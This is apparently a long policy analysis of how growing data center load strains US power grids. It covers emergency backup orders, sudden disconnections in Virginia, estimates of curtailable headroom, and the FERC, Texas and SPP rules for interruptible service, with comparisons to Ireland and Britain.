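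Capstone's analysts had a more practical doubt. Grid operators, they argued, have no way to dispatch these engines and cannot directly make customers run them. PJM's procedure answers part of this, since the instruction passes through the utility, which controls the wire. A utility that stops delivering power doesn't need to command the engine, because the engine will start by itself. But the statute lets the secretary require delivery, and an order to stop delivering is a less natural reading of that word. PJM's request for explicit cover to disconnect sites suggests that it saw the gap. (A state can close it with legislation, as Texas has.)

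In September 2026, a federal appeals court struck down one of the department's section 202(c) orders to keep old power plants open, the first such ruling in a series of challenges. The order covered a Michigan coal plant that its owner had planned to retire. The court ruled that section 202(c) applies only to threats to the grid that need the department's immediate action, and left planned retirements to state regulators, the Congressional Research Service reports.

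The backup orders look safer under that test because PJM asked for them, they last a few days, and a heat wave is an immediate risk. They would look weaker if PJM needed them every summer, because the department's 1981 rules require a utility to "solve long-term problems itself", and a shortage that returns with each heat wave is a long-term problem. States could instead include the switch to backup generators in a data center's terms of retail service.

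### When data centers leave without being asked

On July 10, 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data center load to drop off the grid. Operators had not expected the drop, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The line's protection worked as designed and disconnected the fault each time, but automatic switches kept trying to restore the line, which brought the fault back. As a result, voltage at nearby sites dipped briefly six times within 82 seconds.

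A UPS can cover a dip that lasts a fraction of a second and then return to grid power. Many UPSs at these sites also counted the dips. After three within a minute, the control system moved the site to its generators and kept it there until someone switched it back by hand. Bauer (2025) calls this a "3 strikes you're out" approach in the NERC presentation *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*.

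Each owner's choice made sense because, according to Power Magazine, switching to batteries unnecessarily costs almost nothing, while losing power to a rack of servers can cost a great deal. But companies had used the same designs on many campuses, so the same voltage dips made many sites switch at once.

A sudden loss of load is dangerous because turbines at first keep receiving the same steam or gas, so the generators speed up and frequency rises above 60 hertz. Voltage also rises. Heavy current lowers voltage along a line, so operators run equipment to raise it, and that equipment keeps raising the voltage after the current disappears. High voltage can damage equipment or cause other customers and power plants to disconnect, which makes the imbalance harder to control. In 2024, operators had to lower the voltage, but neither voltage nor frequency reached a dangerous level.

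The event on July 22, 2026, was more than twice as large. At 7:56 a.m., a mechanical failure took out another 230 kV line in northern Virginia, and 2,970 MW of data centers disconnected from the grid. The voltage then rose, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect, according to PJM. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. The net drop of about 3,800 MW was more than half of the data center load in the Dominion zone, and it had much the same effect as three large nuclear reactors starting at full power at once. PJM cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, which was inside the 30-minute limit.

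This event differed in its timing from the switch that PJM prepared for on July 2. At 5:32 p.m. on July 2, the region was short of power, and PJM would have had 15 minutes to adjust as sites left the grid in known amounts. On the morning of July 22, the region had power to spare, and grid operators had no warning. The generators at each site do the same job in both cases. Grid Status' *Byte Blackouts* aptly calls the 2024 load "overly flexible", since grid operators had no control over when it left or came back.

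Texas has had the same problem as Virginia. In December 2022, a failed transformer in west Texas caused cryptocurrency miners, data centers and oil and gas sites using nearly 1,700 MW to disconnect, about 5% of the state grid's demand, McLaughlin reported. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has counted at least 26 sudden disconnections by data centers or miners since 2023. In May 2026 it identified four groups of large users that could each trigger the loss of more than 5,000 MW under certain faults, according to the Miami Herald.

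### NERC's alert and the duty to ride through

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert about these loads. Level 3, "Essential Action", is the highest level on NERC's scale for notices to the industry, which is separate from the Energy Emergency Alert scale. It was the third Level 3 notice in NERC's 58 years, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

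NERC had already recommended precautions in a milder alert, and the replies showed that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate procedures (NERC, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, 2026). NERC said it went further because large sites were dropping off the grid and their power draw was oscillating, both within seconds, which left operators almost no time to respond (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026).

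The alert lists seven actions for grid operators, planners and transmission owners. They include collecting data on how each site's equipment behaves and studying at least once a year whether areas with large computing loads would stay stable after a fault, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). Recipients had to answer 33 questions by August, but NERC cannot fine them for ignoring the actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Data centers had no obligations because NERC had no category for them. It has proposed one for sites with at least 20 MW of connected load at 60 kV or above and at least 1 MW of computing.

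The missing rule is a ride-through requirement, which would oblige a site to stay connected through disturbances up to a stated depth and length. It might require a site to stay on if voltage fell to a quarter of normal for a fifth of a second, or to 80% for two seconds. The batteries could still carry the servers during the dip, but the site would have to resume its normal draw promptly afterward and could not lock itself off the grid after a third dip. Most faults clear within about a tenth of a second, so six of them would use very little of a battery that lasts minutes. The owner would bear some extra battery wear and a small risk that the dips were the start of a real outage, in which case the generators would still be available.

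The electronics in wind and solar farms also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and in 2019 PJM and its members agreed on voluntary ride-through guidelines for those farms. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thinks data centers "are disconnecting too early" for a similar reason.

Binding rules will take longer. On July 16, six days before the largest disconnection, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for computing loads by December 31, 2026. That set will not include ride-through standards, which PJM expects in 2027. NERC must also produce a plan for further standards by March, Utility Dive reported. PJM is considering its own requirements for new connections. "You really need these requirements in place before the load comes on the system," Souder told members in August. By then, PJM had already connected about 11,000 MW of data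 centers without them.

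## How much new load fits if it can be interrupted

Power companies build enough plants to meet demand on the year's few worst evenings, so some of those plants stand idle for most of the year. New data centers could use this idle capacity if they drew less from the grid on those evenings. Headroom is the new load that existing supply can serve under this condition. It depends on how much curtailment the new customers will accept.

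### Measuring headroom

Planners can estimate spare capacity from a load-duration curve, which sorts the load in each of the year's 8,760 hours from highest to lowest. The curve usually drops steeply from the annual peak over the first few dozen hours, then slopes gently. A new load that draws the same power all year raises the whole curve by that amount. The new load has to cut back in the hours when the raised curve is above the supply the grid can count on.

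Suppose a grid has 100 GW of firm supply and an existing load that peaks at 100 GW. It can serve a new constant load of 5 GW in full whenever existing load is 95 GW or less. If the combined load exceeds supply for 40 hours a year, by 2 GW on average, the new load must be cut by 80 GWh. It would otherwise use 43,800 GWh a year (5 × 8,760), so its curtailment rate is 0.18%. At that rate, the grid has 5 GW of headroom.

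If *L* is the existing load in a given hour, *N* the new load and *C* the firm supply, the cut in that hour is *L* + *N* − *C*, or zero if that is negative. The curtailment rate is the year's total cuts divided by 8,760 × *N*.

The rate measures energy, so it can understate how severe the cuts are. The 40 hours are 0.46% of the year, and during them the new load still draws an average of 3 GW of its 5 GW. But in the one hour when existing load reaches 100 GW, the new load must draw no power.

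### The Duke estimate

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, Duke University, 2025) estimates how much interruptible load could be added in 22 balancing authorities, such as PJM, that together serve about 95% of US peak load. It uses hourly loads from 2016 to 2024 and takes each area's highest summer and winter loads in those years as the most its planners were prepared to serve. It then finds the constant new load at which curtailment, averaged over the nine years, equals a chosen rate.

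| Curtailment rate | US headroom | PJM headroom | Hours with any cut, per year | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 13.3 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 17.8 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 23.6 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The figures for the 22 areas add up to the national totals, the lowest of which, 76 GW, is about 10% of US peak load. At the 0.25% rate, a site loses the equivalent of 22 hours at full power a year, spread over 85 hours, so the average cut is about a quarter of its load. In roughly 12 of those hours, it must cut more than half.

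Dividing the hours of cuts by their average length gives about 50 cuts a year at the lowest rate and nearly 150 at the highest. In Latitude Media's *The US grid may have over 100 GW of load to spare*, Norris said that cuts of about two hours suit ordinary lithium-ion batteries, especially if the battery doesn't have to power the whole site.

Accepting more curtailment brings diminishing returns. In PJM, each doubling of the curtailment rate adds only about a third to the headroom for new load, because the load duration curve flattens below the peak and each extra gigawatt requires curtailment in many more hours.

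Some readers took the result much further than the researchers did. CFR's *America May Not Need Massive Energy Build-Out to Power AI Revolution* presented it as roughly 100 GW that could connect with no new supply or delivery upgrades. Norris and colleagues call it a first-order estimate and warn against reading it to mean that the country needs no new peaking plants or lines. Norris (2025) told Congress that the United States has to "plan and invest in long lead resources". Specialists disagree mostly about how far the estimate falls when its simplifications are removed.

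### Full lines

The Duke researchers did not model the transmission network. A region can have 18 GW of spare supply that cannot reach the places where companies want to build, as happened on July 2, when the lines into Virginia and Maryland were full. According to Power Magazine, the chief executive of Gridraven, which sells forecasts of line capacity, thinks congestion could wipe out most of the potential the Duke researchers found. Gridraven has a commercial interest in that argument, but Norris and colleagues acknowledge that a large new site could stay within the regional peak and still overload nearby lines.

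The best public evidence on the size of the problem is *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), a study by the software companies Camus and encoord and a Princeton laboratory. Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. The team used one PJM utility's actual transmission model to simulate a year of operation with a 500 MW data center added at each of six places, one at a time.

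Two of the sites, both beside the utility's largest lines, could take the full load at any hour. Three others needed cuts in 7 to 13 hours a year, none lasting more than five hours. The sixth, code-named Hare, could count on only 154 MW. It needed cuts in 35 hours. The longest cut lasted 16 hours, and the deepest was 281 MW.

Regional shortages would add to these limits. Brancucci and colleagues estimate that PJM as a whole would lack generation for interruptible customers for 32 hours a year, in two or three events of about 8 to 16 hours each. Their model of regional supply worked by season instead of by hour, so they could not tell how often the two kinds of shortage would coincide. If the shortages never coincided, the sites would face cuts in 32 to 67 hours a year. That is less than 1% of the time, which supports the Duke researchers' broad claim for single sites in one utility's territory,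 but the events are several times longer than the Duke average.

### Hotter summers and a moving baseline

Future heat waves may be worse than any in the nine years of records. If a heat wave raised existing load in the example to 103 GW and cut supply to 97 GW, the grid would be 6 GW short even with the new data centers switched off.

Norris and colleagues answer that their limit is cautious because grids' reserve margins should let them serve more than their past record load. In July 2026, PJM did serve about 10 GW more than its highest load in 2016–2024. But it could do this only with thousands of megawatts of demand response and plants running past their permit limits, so it had no power to spare for a new customer at that hour.

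The reserve margin also shrinks as ordinary load grows and plants retire. Each gigawatt of new firm load uses up at least a gigawatt of headroom. According to the University of Chicago, PJM projects that its surplus will become a shortage of nearly 27 GW by 2035, with data centers responsible for about 94% of the growth in demand. The 17.8 GW figure describes PJM's grid through 2024, and the grid of 2026 probably has less room.

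### Plants out for repair

The Duke researchers used the summer limit for April, May, September and October because they thought cuts were less likely in those months. In effect, they assumed that a grid can serve as much load in May as in August. PJM's highest load in the nine years they studied was roughly 150 GW, so by their method a load of 136 GW in May leaves more than 10 GW to spare. When PJM reached that load on May 19, 2026, it was already at a level 1 alert and calling on demand response because so many plants were under repair.

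In the 100 GW example, suppose owners take 20 GW of plants out of service in April and the highest April load is 76 GW. The grid then has 4 GW of room, so either the new 5 GW load has to cut back on an ordinary spring day or an owner has to postpone a repair. The original 40 hours don't include these spring hours, and a contract that allows interruption only in summer and winter emergencies wouldn't cover them.

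### When a cut fails

The calculation also assumes that every site cuts back when called. If 18 GW of data centers had connected to PJM on the promise to cut back and 10% of that load failed to respond in the tightest hour, PJM would be short by 1.8 GW and might have to black out other customers. PJM's existing demand response customers delivered only two thirds of their commitments in 2025.

In November 2025, PJM's independent market monitor objected mainly that PJM cannot dispatch individual data centers as it dispatches power plants, according to Energy Central's *Is data center flexibility a 'regulatory fiction'?* The monitor also calculated that capacity costs would rise from about $400 million to over $5.4 billion if 10% of the new AI load failed to cut back when needed. The increase is probably so large because an auction's clearing price applies to every megawatt bought, so a small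 shortage raises the price of all of them. This is a good reason to test data centers and penalize those that fail to cut back, but it would justify ignoring flexibility altogether only if nobody could make the cuts dependable.

Norris and colleagues also mention that a rapid drop in large loads could upset local voltage, as the sudden disconnections in northern Virginia did.

### Many users of the same spare hours

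The Duke figure is the total headroom in each region, which all new flexible load there has to share. PJM's planners forecast about 24 GW of data center growth between 2025 and 2030, more than the 17.8 GW of headroom at the 0.5% rate and slightly more than the 23.6 GW at 1%.

New sites can increase curtailment for those already connected. If the 100 GW grid's curve has the same shape as PJM's, doubling the new load from 5 GW to 10 GW would raise the curtailment rate from 0.18% to nearly 1%. If cuts were shared equally, every site would face the higher rate, including those that had signed up for 0.18%. If the latest arrivals had to cut first, the original sites would stay at 0.18% and the second 5 GW would face about 1.8%. Brancucci and colleagues leave open whether to divide cuts in either of these ways or by auction.

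The same team modeled adding all six data centers at once, at 700 MW each instead of 500 MW. The most constrained site then needed cuts in 166 hours a year, up from 35, and the energy it lost rose more than tenfold to 24,628 MWh. Part of the increase comes from the bigger sites, and the team thinks the rest reflects congestion on a few lines. It notes that all six are unlikely to connect at the same time. But Northern Virginia's cluster is much larger than the 4.2 GW modeled, so similar congestion is a realistic concern there.

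On-site power could let more data centers run during the same hours. Evolved Energy Research modeled California and concluded that flexibility requirements could allow large-scale data center growth on existing capacity. In its model, the cheapest mix of on-site generators and batteries changes as more flexible load is added.

### How deep the cuts have to go

Headroom also depends on how much of its load a site can cut. Suppose the 100 GW grid had 103 GW of supply. With no flexibility, 3 GW of new load would fit at the peak. If the new data centers could cut their draw by 25%, only the remaining 75% would have to fit into 3 GW, so the grid could take 4 GW. With 40% cuts it could take 5 GW. New load *N* that can cut a share *d* of its draw fits only if *N* × (1 − *d*) is no more than the spare supply at the peak. The much larger Duke totals are possible only because the method lets the new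 load fall to zero when necessary.

This explains most of the gap between the Duke figures and the Princeton part of the Camus study. Brancucci and colleagues assumed that PJM had no surplus generation and modeled its grid in 2030, after about 20 GW of plants had retired. Each additional gigawatt of firm data center load then required 2.17 GW of new plants and batteries, at full rated output, and raised yearly costs by $764 million. Making 20% of the load interruptible avoided 273 MW of that construction and $78 million, or about 10% of the cost. Most of the remaining cost recovery the study reports comes from data centers paying for their own energy and new capacity.

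A 2026 Duke follow-up by Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing also looks ten years ahead and finds larger savings. Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility* reports that if data centers left the grid entirely in the costliest 1% or 2% of peak hours, power companies would build up to 15% less new gas capacity, or about 12 GW. Making 20% of the load flexible all year would cut new gas capacity by nearly 20%, and making 50% flexible would cut it by nearly half. Customers could save up to $150 billion in total.

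In the mildest case, the 12 GW reduction is 15% of 80 GW, so companies would still build about 68 GW of gas plants. The model leaves out how anyone would enforce the disconnections, and the Nicholas Institute, the Duke center that published the study, describes its findings as illustrative of broad trends. Ross and Ewing also want researchers to check whether electric vehicles and other customers could provide similar flexibility, according to the Nicholas Institute (2026). If they can, data centers will compete with them for the same spare hours.

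### Lower costs, and sometimes more coal

Flexible data centers can also move work on ordinary days to hours when power is cheap. In *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions*, Senga, Wang and Knittel (2026) simulated this for three US regions in 2030, using a model that chooses the cheapest combination of plants to build, retire and run. They compared data centers with constant load to ones that could move up to a fifth of their load by up to 24 hours.

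| Region | Change in total system cost | Change in CO₂ emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | −5.3% | −38.5% |
| Mid-Atlantic | −4.6% | +4.2% |
| Western states | −2.8% | −1.8% |

Costs fell everywhere because the shifted load moved into hours of low demand and reduced the need for plants that run only at peaks. The effect on emissions depended on which plants supplied the shifted load. In Texas, wind and solar were supplying about 54% of generation, so moving work to windy or sunny hours encouraged companies to build more wind farms and close coal plants. In the Mid-Atlantic without flexibility, coal plants ramped up in the evening and down during the day, when solar output was high. Moving computing out of the evening let the remaining coal plants run more steadily, and their average use rose from 50% to 59% of capacity.

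Two further tests support that explanation. When Senga and colleagues raised the cost of wind and solar by 30% in Texas, flexibility increased emissions there too, by up to 5%. When they put a price of $10 a tonne on CO₂, flexibility reduced Mid-Atlantic emissions by 4%. In *System-Level Impacts of Flexible Data Center Load Scheduling on Cost, Emissions*, Mazumder and Sang (2026) simulated a network of 2,000 connection points and found that delay-tolerant jobs moved toward hours with low prices, which usually had plenty of renewable power. Ross thinks flexibility could raise emissions in the short term, but expects it to lower them over the longer run by favoring renewables over gas.

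The MIT study probably overestimates the savings from shifting load, because it treats shifting as free and assumes it never disrupts work. A busy site that has to drop work loses about $1,800 per megawatt-hour. The study also doesn't model reliability, so its results cannot show how much load fits in an emergency. The effects of shifting are also small compared with those of data center growth itself, which raised Mid-Atlantic emissions by 20% and Texas's costs by up to 30% in the same model.

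*How data centers can better manage energy use* (Dizikes, 2026) reports that data centers would have to shift more than 20% of their consumption, and sometimes closer to 50%. Those percentages appear to refer only to the fifth of the load that the paper defines as flexible. If so, data centers would have to shift about 4% to 10% of their total consumption, which is much easier.

### Several gigawatts for several days

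Curtailment is harder on sites when the hours are bunched together, even though the annual rate stays the same. If all 40 hours in the original example fell in one heat wave, eight hours a day for five days, the new load would still give up 80 GWh, or 0.18% of its annual demand. But it would lose 16 GWh each day, compared with 4 GWh if the same hours came as twenty two-hour events on separate days. For a 100 MW site, that is 320 MWh a day instead of 80 MWh, so a site that relied on batteries would need four times as much storage.

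The average cut can be short even when some cuts last many hours. Nine one-hour cuts and one 12-hour cut average 2.1 hours, the same as the Duke average at the 0.5% rate. The Duke rates are also averages over nine years. If the rate were 0.3% in eight of those years and 2.1% in the other, the average would be 0.5%, and a site that had planned for the average would face about four times as much curtailment in the bad year.

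Data centers that can cut their power use for only five hours can still cover an eight-hour shortage if the grid operator staggers the cuts and the worst of the shortage is brief. If heat keeps existing load at the grid's limit for all eight hours, the new load has to stay off the whole time, and the grid cannot serve sites that can stay off for only five.

PJM's loads this summer allow a rough test of the Duke study's estimate that PJM could add 17.8 GW of flexible load at the 0.5% rate. If PJM had already added that load and could serve no more than the 162.7 GW it served at the July 2 peak, the new sites would have had to cut about 5 GW at the peak on June 30, 17 GW on July 1, all 17.8 GW on July 2 and 14.5 GW on July 3. That limit is generous, because PJM was using emergency measures then. The cuts on the last three days would each have exceeded 80% of the sites' draw, while the Phoenix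 trial achieved a 25% cut for three hours.

Backup generators could make cuts that deep possible. Supplying 17.8 GW for eight hours a day would take about 142 GWh, or roughly 10 million gallons of diesel. Much of the headroom on the worst days would then depend on diesel engines running near people's homes. The Duke method counts switching to those generators as curtailment.

The Hare site's transmission cuts were also clustered, with all 35 hours for the year falling on three consecutive days during a January cold spell. To keep the site running through the cuts, Brancucci and colleagues gave it about 150 MW of four-hour batteries and 50 to 60 MW of gas generators, and assumed it could also cut its computing load by a quarter. The batteries held about 600 MWh, but the longest of the four cuts required 2,299 MWh.

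## Rules that make data centers interruptible

Headroom exists only if new data centers cut their power use when the grid is short of supply, so a grid operator or utility needs the right to make them do it. That right comes from a statute, a contract or a tariff, the set of prices and terms that a regulator approves for a service. Texas put it in state law in 2025, and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) has had it in its tariff since July 2026. In November 2026, all six grid operators under FERC's authority filed proposals for large loads.

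### Firm, interruptible and non-firm service

Classes of service differ in what triggers a cut, who orders it, which customers are cut first, how much notice they get and what they receive in return.

| | Firm service | Firm service with demand response | Interruptible or non-firm service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No other measure is left | A call under the program | A condition named in the contract or tariff |
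| Who orders the cut | Grid operator sets the amount, utility picks the circuits | Grid operator | Grid operator or utility |
| Place in the order | Last | Before load shedding | Before load shedding |
| Notice | Minutes at most | 30, 60 or 120 minutes in PJM | Whatever the terms say |
| In return | Nothing | Payment | Lower rates or an earlier connection |

A demand response customer has firm service and agrees to cut back in exchange for payment, an arrangement it can drop when the agreement ends. An interruptible customer lacks firm service for at least part of its load. "Non-firm" means much the same thing but usually describes the use of transmission lines, while "interruptible" usually describes a retail contract.

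The distinction matters most to planners, who have to provide enough lines and power plants to serve firm load at its peak. They can leave non-firm load out of that calculation, so a non-firm site can connect before new lines and plants are finished. But if the site fails to cut back, planners have not arranged any capacity to serve it.

A presentation to NEPOOL, New England's association of power market participants, lists three services of this kind that FERC wants grid operators to offer. For example, a 300 MW data center might want to connect where the lines can always carry 180 MW, and upgrades for the other 120 MW will take three years.

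- With **interim non-firm service**, the site can draw 300 MW at once but has to cut back when the grid is short of room. Its service becomes firm when the upgrades are finished.
- With **firm contract demand**, the site has firm service for 180 MW and promises never to draw more from the grid. It has to cover the rest with its own generators or batteries, or do less computing.
- With **non-firm contract demand**, the site can draw a further 120 MW whenever there is room, and the utility need not build the upgrades.

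The last two can be combined, so a single building can have firm service for 180 MW and non-firm service for 120 MW.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new sites of 75 MW or more, and the state's Public Utility Commission may lower that threshold. The law gives ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, three ways to reduce these sites' power use.

The best-known rule requires sites that connect after December 31, 2025 to have equipment in place beforehand that lets the utility cut their load during load shedding. A large data center usually connects straight to high-voltage lines, outside the neighborhood circuits that utilities rotate in a blackout. Without the equipment, it could keep drawing hundreds of megawatts while nearby homes had no power. The law exempts critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities.

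In a grid emergency, ERCOT can also have utilities require large sites, after reasonable notice, to either start their backup generators or cut their load. This covers sites whose generators can supply at least half of their demand and cannot send power to the grid. Because the duty comes with the grid connection, it avoids the doubt about whether federal emergency orders can apply to a customer's own generators.

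Under the third method, ERCOT buys power reductions from large customers through competitive bidding and calls on those customers at least 24 hours before an expected emergency. Sites that already cut back when prices rise cannot take part, since ERCOT would be paying for reductions it would get anyway.

A site subject only to the disconnection rule is still a firm customer, because its utility can disconnect it only once load shedding has begun. The backup rule is closer to interruptible service because it applies in emergencies that may not lead to blackouts. Sites receive no payment under either rule. The law left important details to the commission and ERCOT, including how much notice is reasonable.

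Texas could put all of this in one statute because FERC does not regulate wholesale rates on most of the state's grid. In other states, the authority to interrupt a data center is divided between federal and state regulators.

### The Southwest Power Pool's conditional service

SPP classes a site as a high-impact large load at 10 MW if it connects at 69 kV or below, and at 50 MW if it connects at a higher voltage. FERC approved SPP's conditional service for these sites on June 5, 2026, according to Certrec's *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service*. Sites that take this service connect sooner, but SPP can cut their service when the grid is strained, according to Howland's (2026) *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*.

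The service took effect on July 1, and SPP was already planning refinements that month, according to Climate Solutions Law. When SPP needed emergency measures later in July, the service was so new that it probably had few customers whose power could be cut. No heat wave has yet tested the service at scale.

### From a national proposal to six regional orders

Energy Secretary Chris Wright started the federal process on October 23, 2025, by directing FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW. FERC then sought comment on ideas that included faster grid studies, possibly completed in 60 days, for data centers that agreed to curtailment. Those data centers might also have to pay the full cost of the upgrades they needed.

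FERC first addressed co-location, in which data centers are built beside power plants. In December, FERC (2025) found PJM's tariff unreasonable, partly because it offered no service for sites that could limit how much power they drew from the grid. FERC ordered PJM to create the three services described above. JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* describes the interim service as a response to long waits for ordinary connections.

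When a data center is co-located with a power plant, an outage at the plant can both reduce the grid's supply and add to its demand. Suppose a 300 MW data center sits beside a 500 MW plant that sends its other 200 MW to the grid. If the plant breaks down and the data center draws its 300 MW from the grid instead, the region is 500 MW worse off, as much as if the whole plant had been serving other customers. PJM (2026) told FERC in April that non-firm service would be available during such an outage. The data center could then buy power from the grid on an ordinary day but would have to go without when supply is tight.

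PJM also argued in that brief that a site on interim service should have no access to the neighboring plant's output once PJM curtails the site. The arithmetic supports PJM if the plant already serves the region. If the data center stops drawing from the grid but takes 300 MW straight from the plant, the grid still gets only 200 MW, so the curtailment frees no power for other customers. PJM's argument is weaker for a new plant that the data center's owner built for the site, because the region never had that plant's output.

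In June 2026, FERC settled some of the terms for the three services and told PJM to file revisions within 60 days (FERC, 2026). In August, PJM asked for 90 more days so it could write the revisions together with its wider rules for large loads, according to FERC.

Those wider rules respond to a second set of orders, which FERC sent separately on June 18, 2026 to PJM, SPP, the California, New York and New England grid operators, and MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States. Each operator had to defend its tariff or explain how it would change it. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the version sent to PJM, defines a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 MW at one site, connected above 69 kV and not co-located. It calls a large load "flexible" if it is willing and able to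 limit its withdrawals from the grid under certain conditions.

Flexibility is therefore voluntary under FERC's orders. They press grid operators to offer non-firm service, but a data center can still request firm service and wait for it. FERC also wrote that it did not intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements, so the roughly 11 GW of data centers already running in PJM, the sites that mattered in July, would keep theirs.

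FERC did not adopt the national rule that Wright proposed, but it left the proceeding open for possible action in regions without such a grid operator, according to the law firm White & Case. Much of the Southeast has no such operator, including the area served by the Georgia utility that will supply OpenAI's planned 3,200 MW site.

### The November filings

*Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026) reports that all six operators proposed changes instead of defending their existing tariffs. New England's operator filed on November 13; PJM, MISO, and the California and New York operators filed on November 16; and SPP filed on November 18 and 19. Gayed writes for investors and takes the details below from an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

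PJM would study new power plants and large loads together, in one year instead of two, and offer the three services to any qualifying large load. Customers on these services would have to cut their power use within five minutes of PJM's instruction. A site that missed one instruction would lose the service for 120 days, and a second miss would end its service.

The five-minute deadline is a third of the time PJM's procedure allows for switching to backup generators under an emergency order. It is achievable, since the London cluster made deep cuts in about a minute and diesel generators start even faster. But sites will have to automate the response because five minutes leaves no time to call a manager.

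The penalty is far larger than the cost of obeying. At the assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, a 100 MW site that stops all computing for four hours loses about $720,000. If it had no other grid service, a 120-day suspension would cost it about $516 million, or some 700 times as much. This largely answers the market monitor's worry that data centers would ignore the call. The remaining risk is equipment failure, which no penalty can rule out.

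According to Gayed, four of the other operators would require non-firm sites to reduce their load when the wholesale price passed $25 per MWh in SPP, $100 in MISO, $200 in New York or $250 in New England. Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026) also gives the $250 figure. SPP's figure is hard to take literally, because ordinary wholesale power often costs more than $25 and a site cut at that price would be idle for much of the year. It may refer to something narrower, such as the cost of relieving a full transmission line.

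| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What triggers a cut | What the site gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, disconnection | State law | Load shedding | No payment |
| Texas, backup power | State law | Grid emergency | No payment |
| Texas, paid service | State law | Emergency expected at least a day ahead | Payment |
| SPP, conditional service | In force, changes proposed | Tight grid | Earlier connection |
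| PJM | Proposed | PJM's instruction | Earlier connection |
| MISO | Proposed | Price above $100 per MWh | Non-firm connection |
| New York | Proposed | Price above $200 per MWh | Non-firm connection |
| New England | Proposed | Price above $250 per MWh | Non-firm connection |

A price trigger can respond to a local emergency when no regional alert is in force, because wholesale prices differ from place to place and rise where transmission lines are full. But prices can also pass $250 per MWh when no customer is at risk of losing power. A site whose computing is worth $1,800 per MWh would choose to keep running at that price, but the rule makes it stop. The owner has to weigh that loss against the value of connecting sooner.

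FERC had not approved any of these proposals by early December. Comments on the delayed filings are due by December 15, according to the energy research group RMI. PJM asked for a longer comment period of 60 days and a decision within 120 days, according to PJM Inside Lines. That schedule would put the decision in mid-March 2027. A site that then entered a one-year study would not get its results until spring 2028. ISO New England says its process would start on June 1, 2027, and that it plans to file detailed rules on supply for large loads during that year, including a requirement to bring new capacity.

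The filings fall under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which lets a grid operator propose its own terms. FERC can accept or reject a proposal but has little power to rewrite it. If FERC rejects one, it can still impose its own terms through the proceedings it opened in June.

### Who can interrupt a retail customer

Most data centers buy power from a utility under state rules and have no direct contract with the grid operator. FERC's orders therefore refer to the "eligible customer", usually a utility, that takes transmission service on behalf of a large load. If PJM curtails that service, the utility has to pass the cut on to the data center.

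Exelon (2026), which owns utilities in Chicago, Baltimore, Washington and Philadelphia, told PJM's members in March that PJM can order a utility to shed a quantity of load in a region, but that the conditions for interrupting a particular customer are terms of retail service. On Exelon's reading, a named data center can be subject to mandatory interruption only under a retail tariff, which a state commission has to approve.

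Without a matching retail tariff, a utility could hold non-firm transmission service for a site to which it had sold firm retail service. If PJM told the utility to curtail the site on a hot evening, the site's owner would point to a contract that forbade it. States could prevent this by approving such a tariff before a site connects, but PJM's region includes 13 states and Washington, DC, which are not required to act together. FERC rejected PJM's own curtailment plan in October partly because it found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*.

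### Ireland and Britain

Data centers used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. Since 2021, the country's network companies have judged data center applications partly by whether a site could reduce its demand on request and whether it would bring its own generation. The Irish regulator's December 2025 policy requires new data centers to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the capacity they request and takes part in the wholesale market. They must also meet 80% of their annual use with additional renewable power generated in Ireland.

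On an evening of regional shortage, a 100 MW site in Ireland keeps drawing 100 MW while its plant supplies 100 MW, and a 100 MW non-firm site in the United States leaves the grid. Both have the same effect on the balance of supply and demand. But if the Irish plant fails, the site goes on drawing 100 MW, and other customers' supply has to cover it unless the connection contract also allows a cut. If the American site's generators fail, its owner has to stop computing. Non-firm service therefore leaves the risk of failure with the data center, provided that the grid operator enforces its terms.

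The Irish approach has an advantage outside grid emergencies, because a plant in the electricity market can supply other customers when the data center needs less power, while an emergency diesel generator sits idle.

Britain consulted in 2026 on flexible connections for data centers, and the rules for its local networks already offer a useful model. Since April 2023, a network company that offers a curtailable connection has had to state how much curtailment the customer should expect and when the connection will become firm. If the company needs more curtailment than it stated, it has to buy the extra reduction. The limit covers only constraints on the local network, so it does not protect customers in a national shortage.

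As more non-firm sites connect, each one faces more cuts, and the US proposals could leave data centers to deal with that problem. A fixed limit on cuts would solve it. Each site could plan its batteries around the limit, and the network company would have a reason to stop adding non-firm customers once the spare hours are used up, because it would have to pay for cuts beyond the limit.

### A site that becomes critical

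Suppose a 100 MW data center in PJM opens in 2028 to train AI models. Its owner accepts permanent non-firm service because a firm connection would take another four years. By 2031 the training work has moved elsewhere, and 30 MW of the site runs patient records for local hospitals and card payments for several banks. On a hot evening PJM orders the site to cut its full draw within five minutes, and the owner replies that the site is now critical infrastructure.

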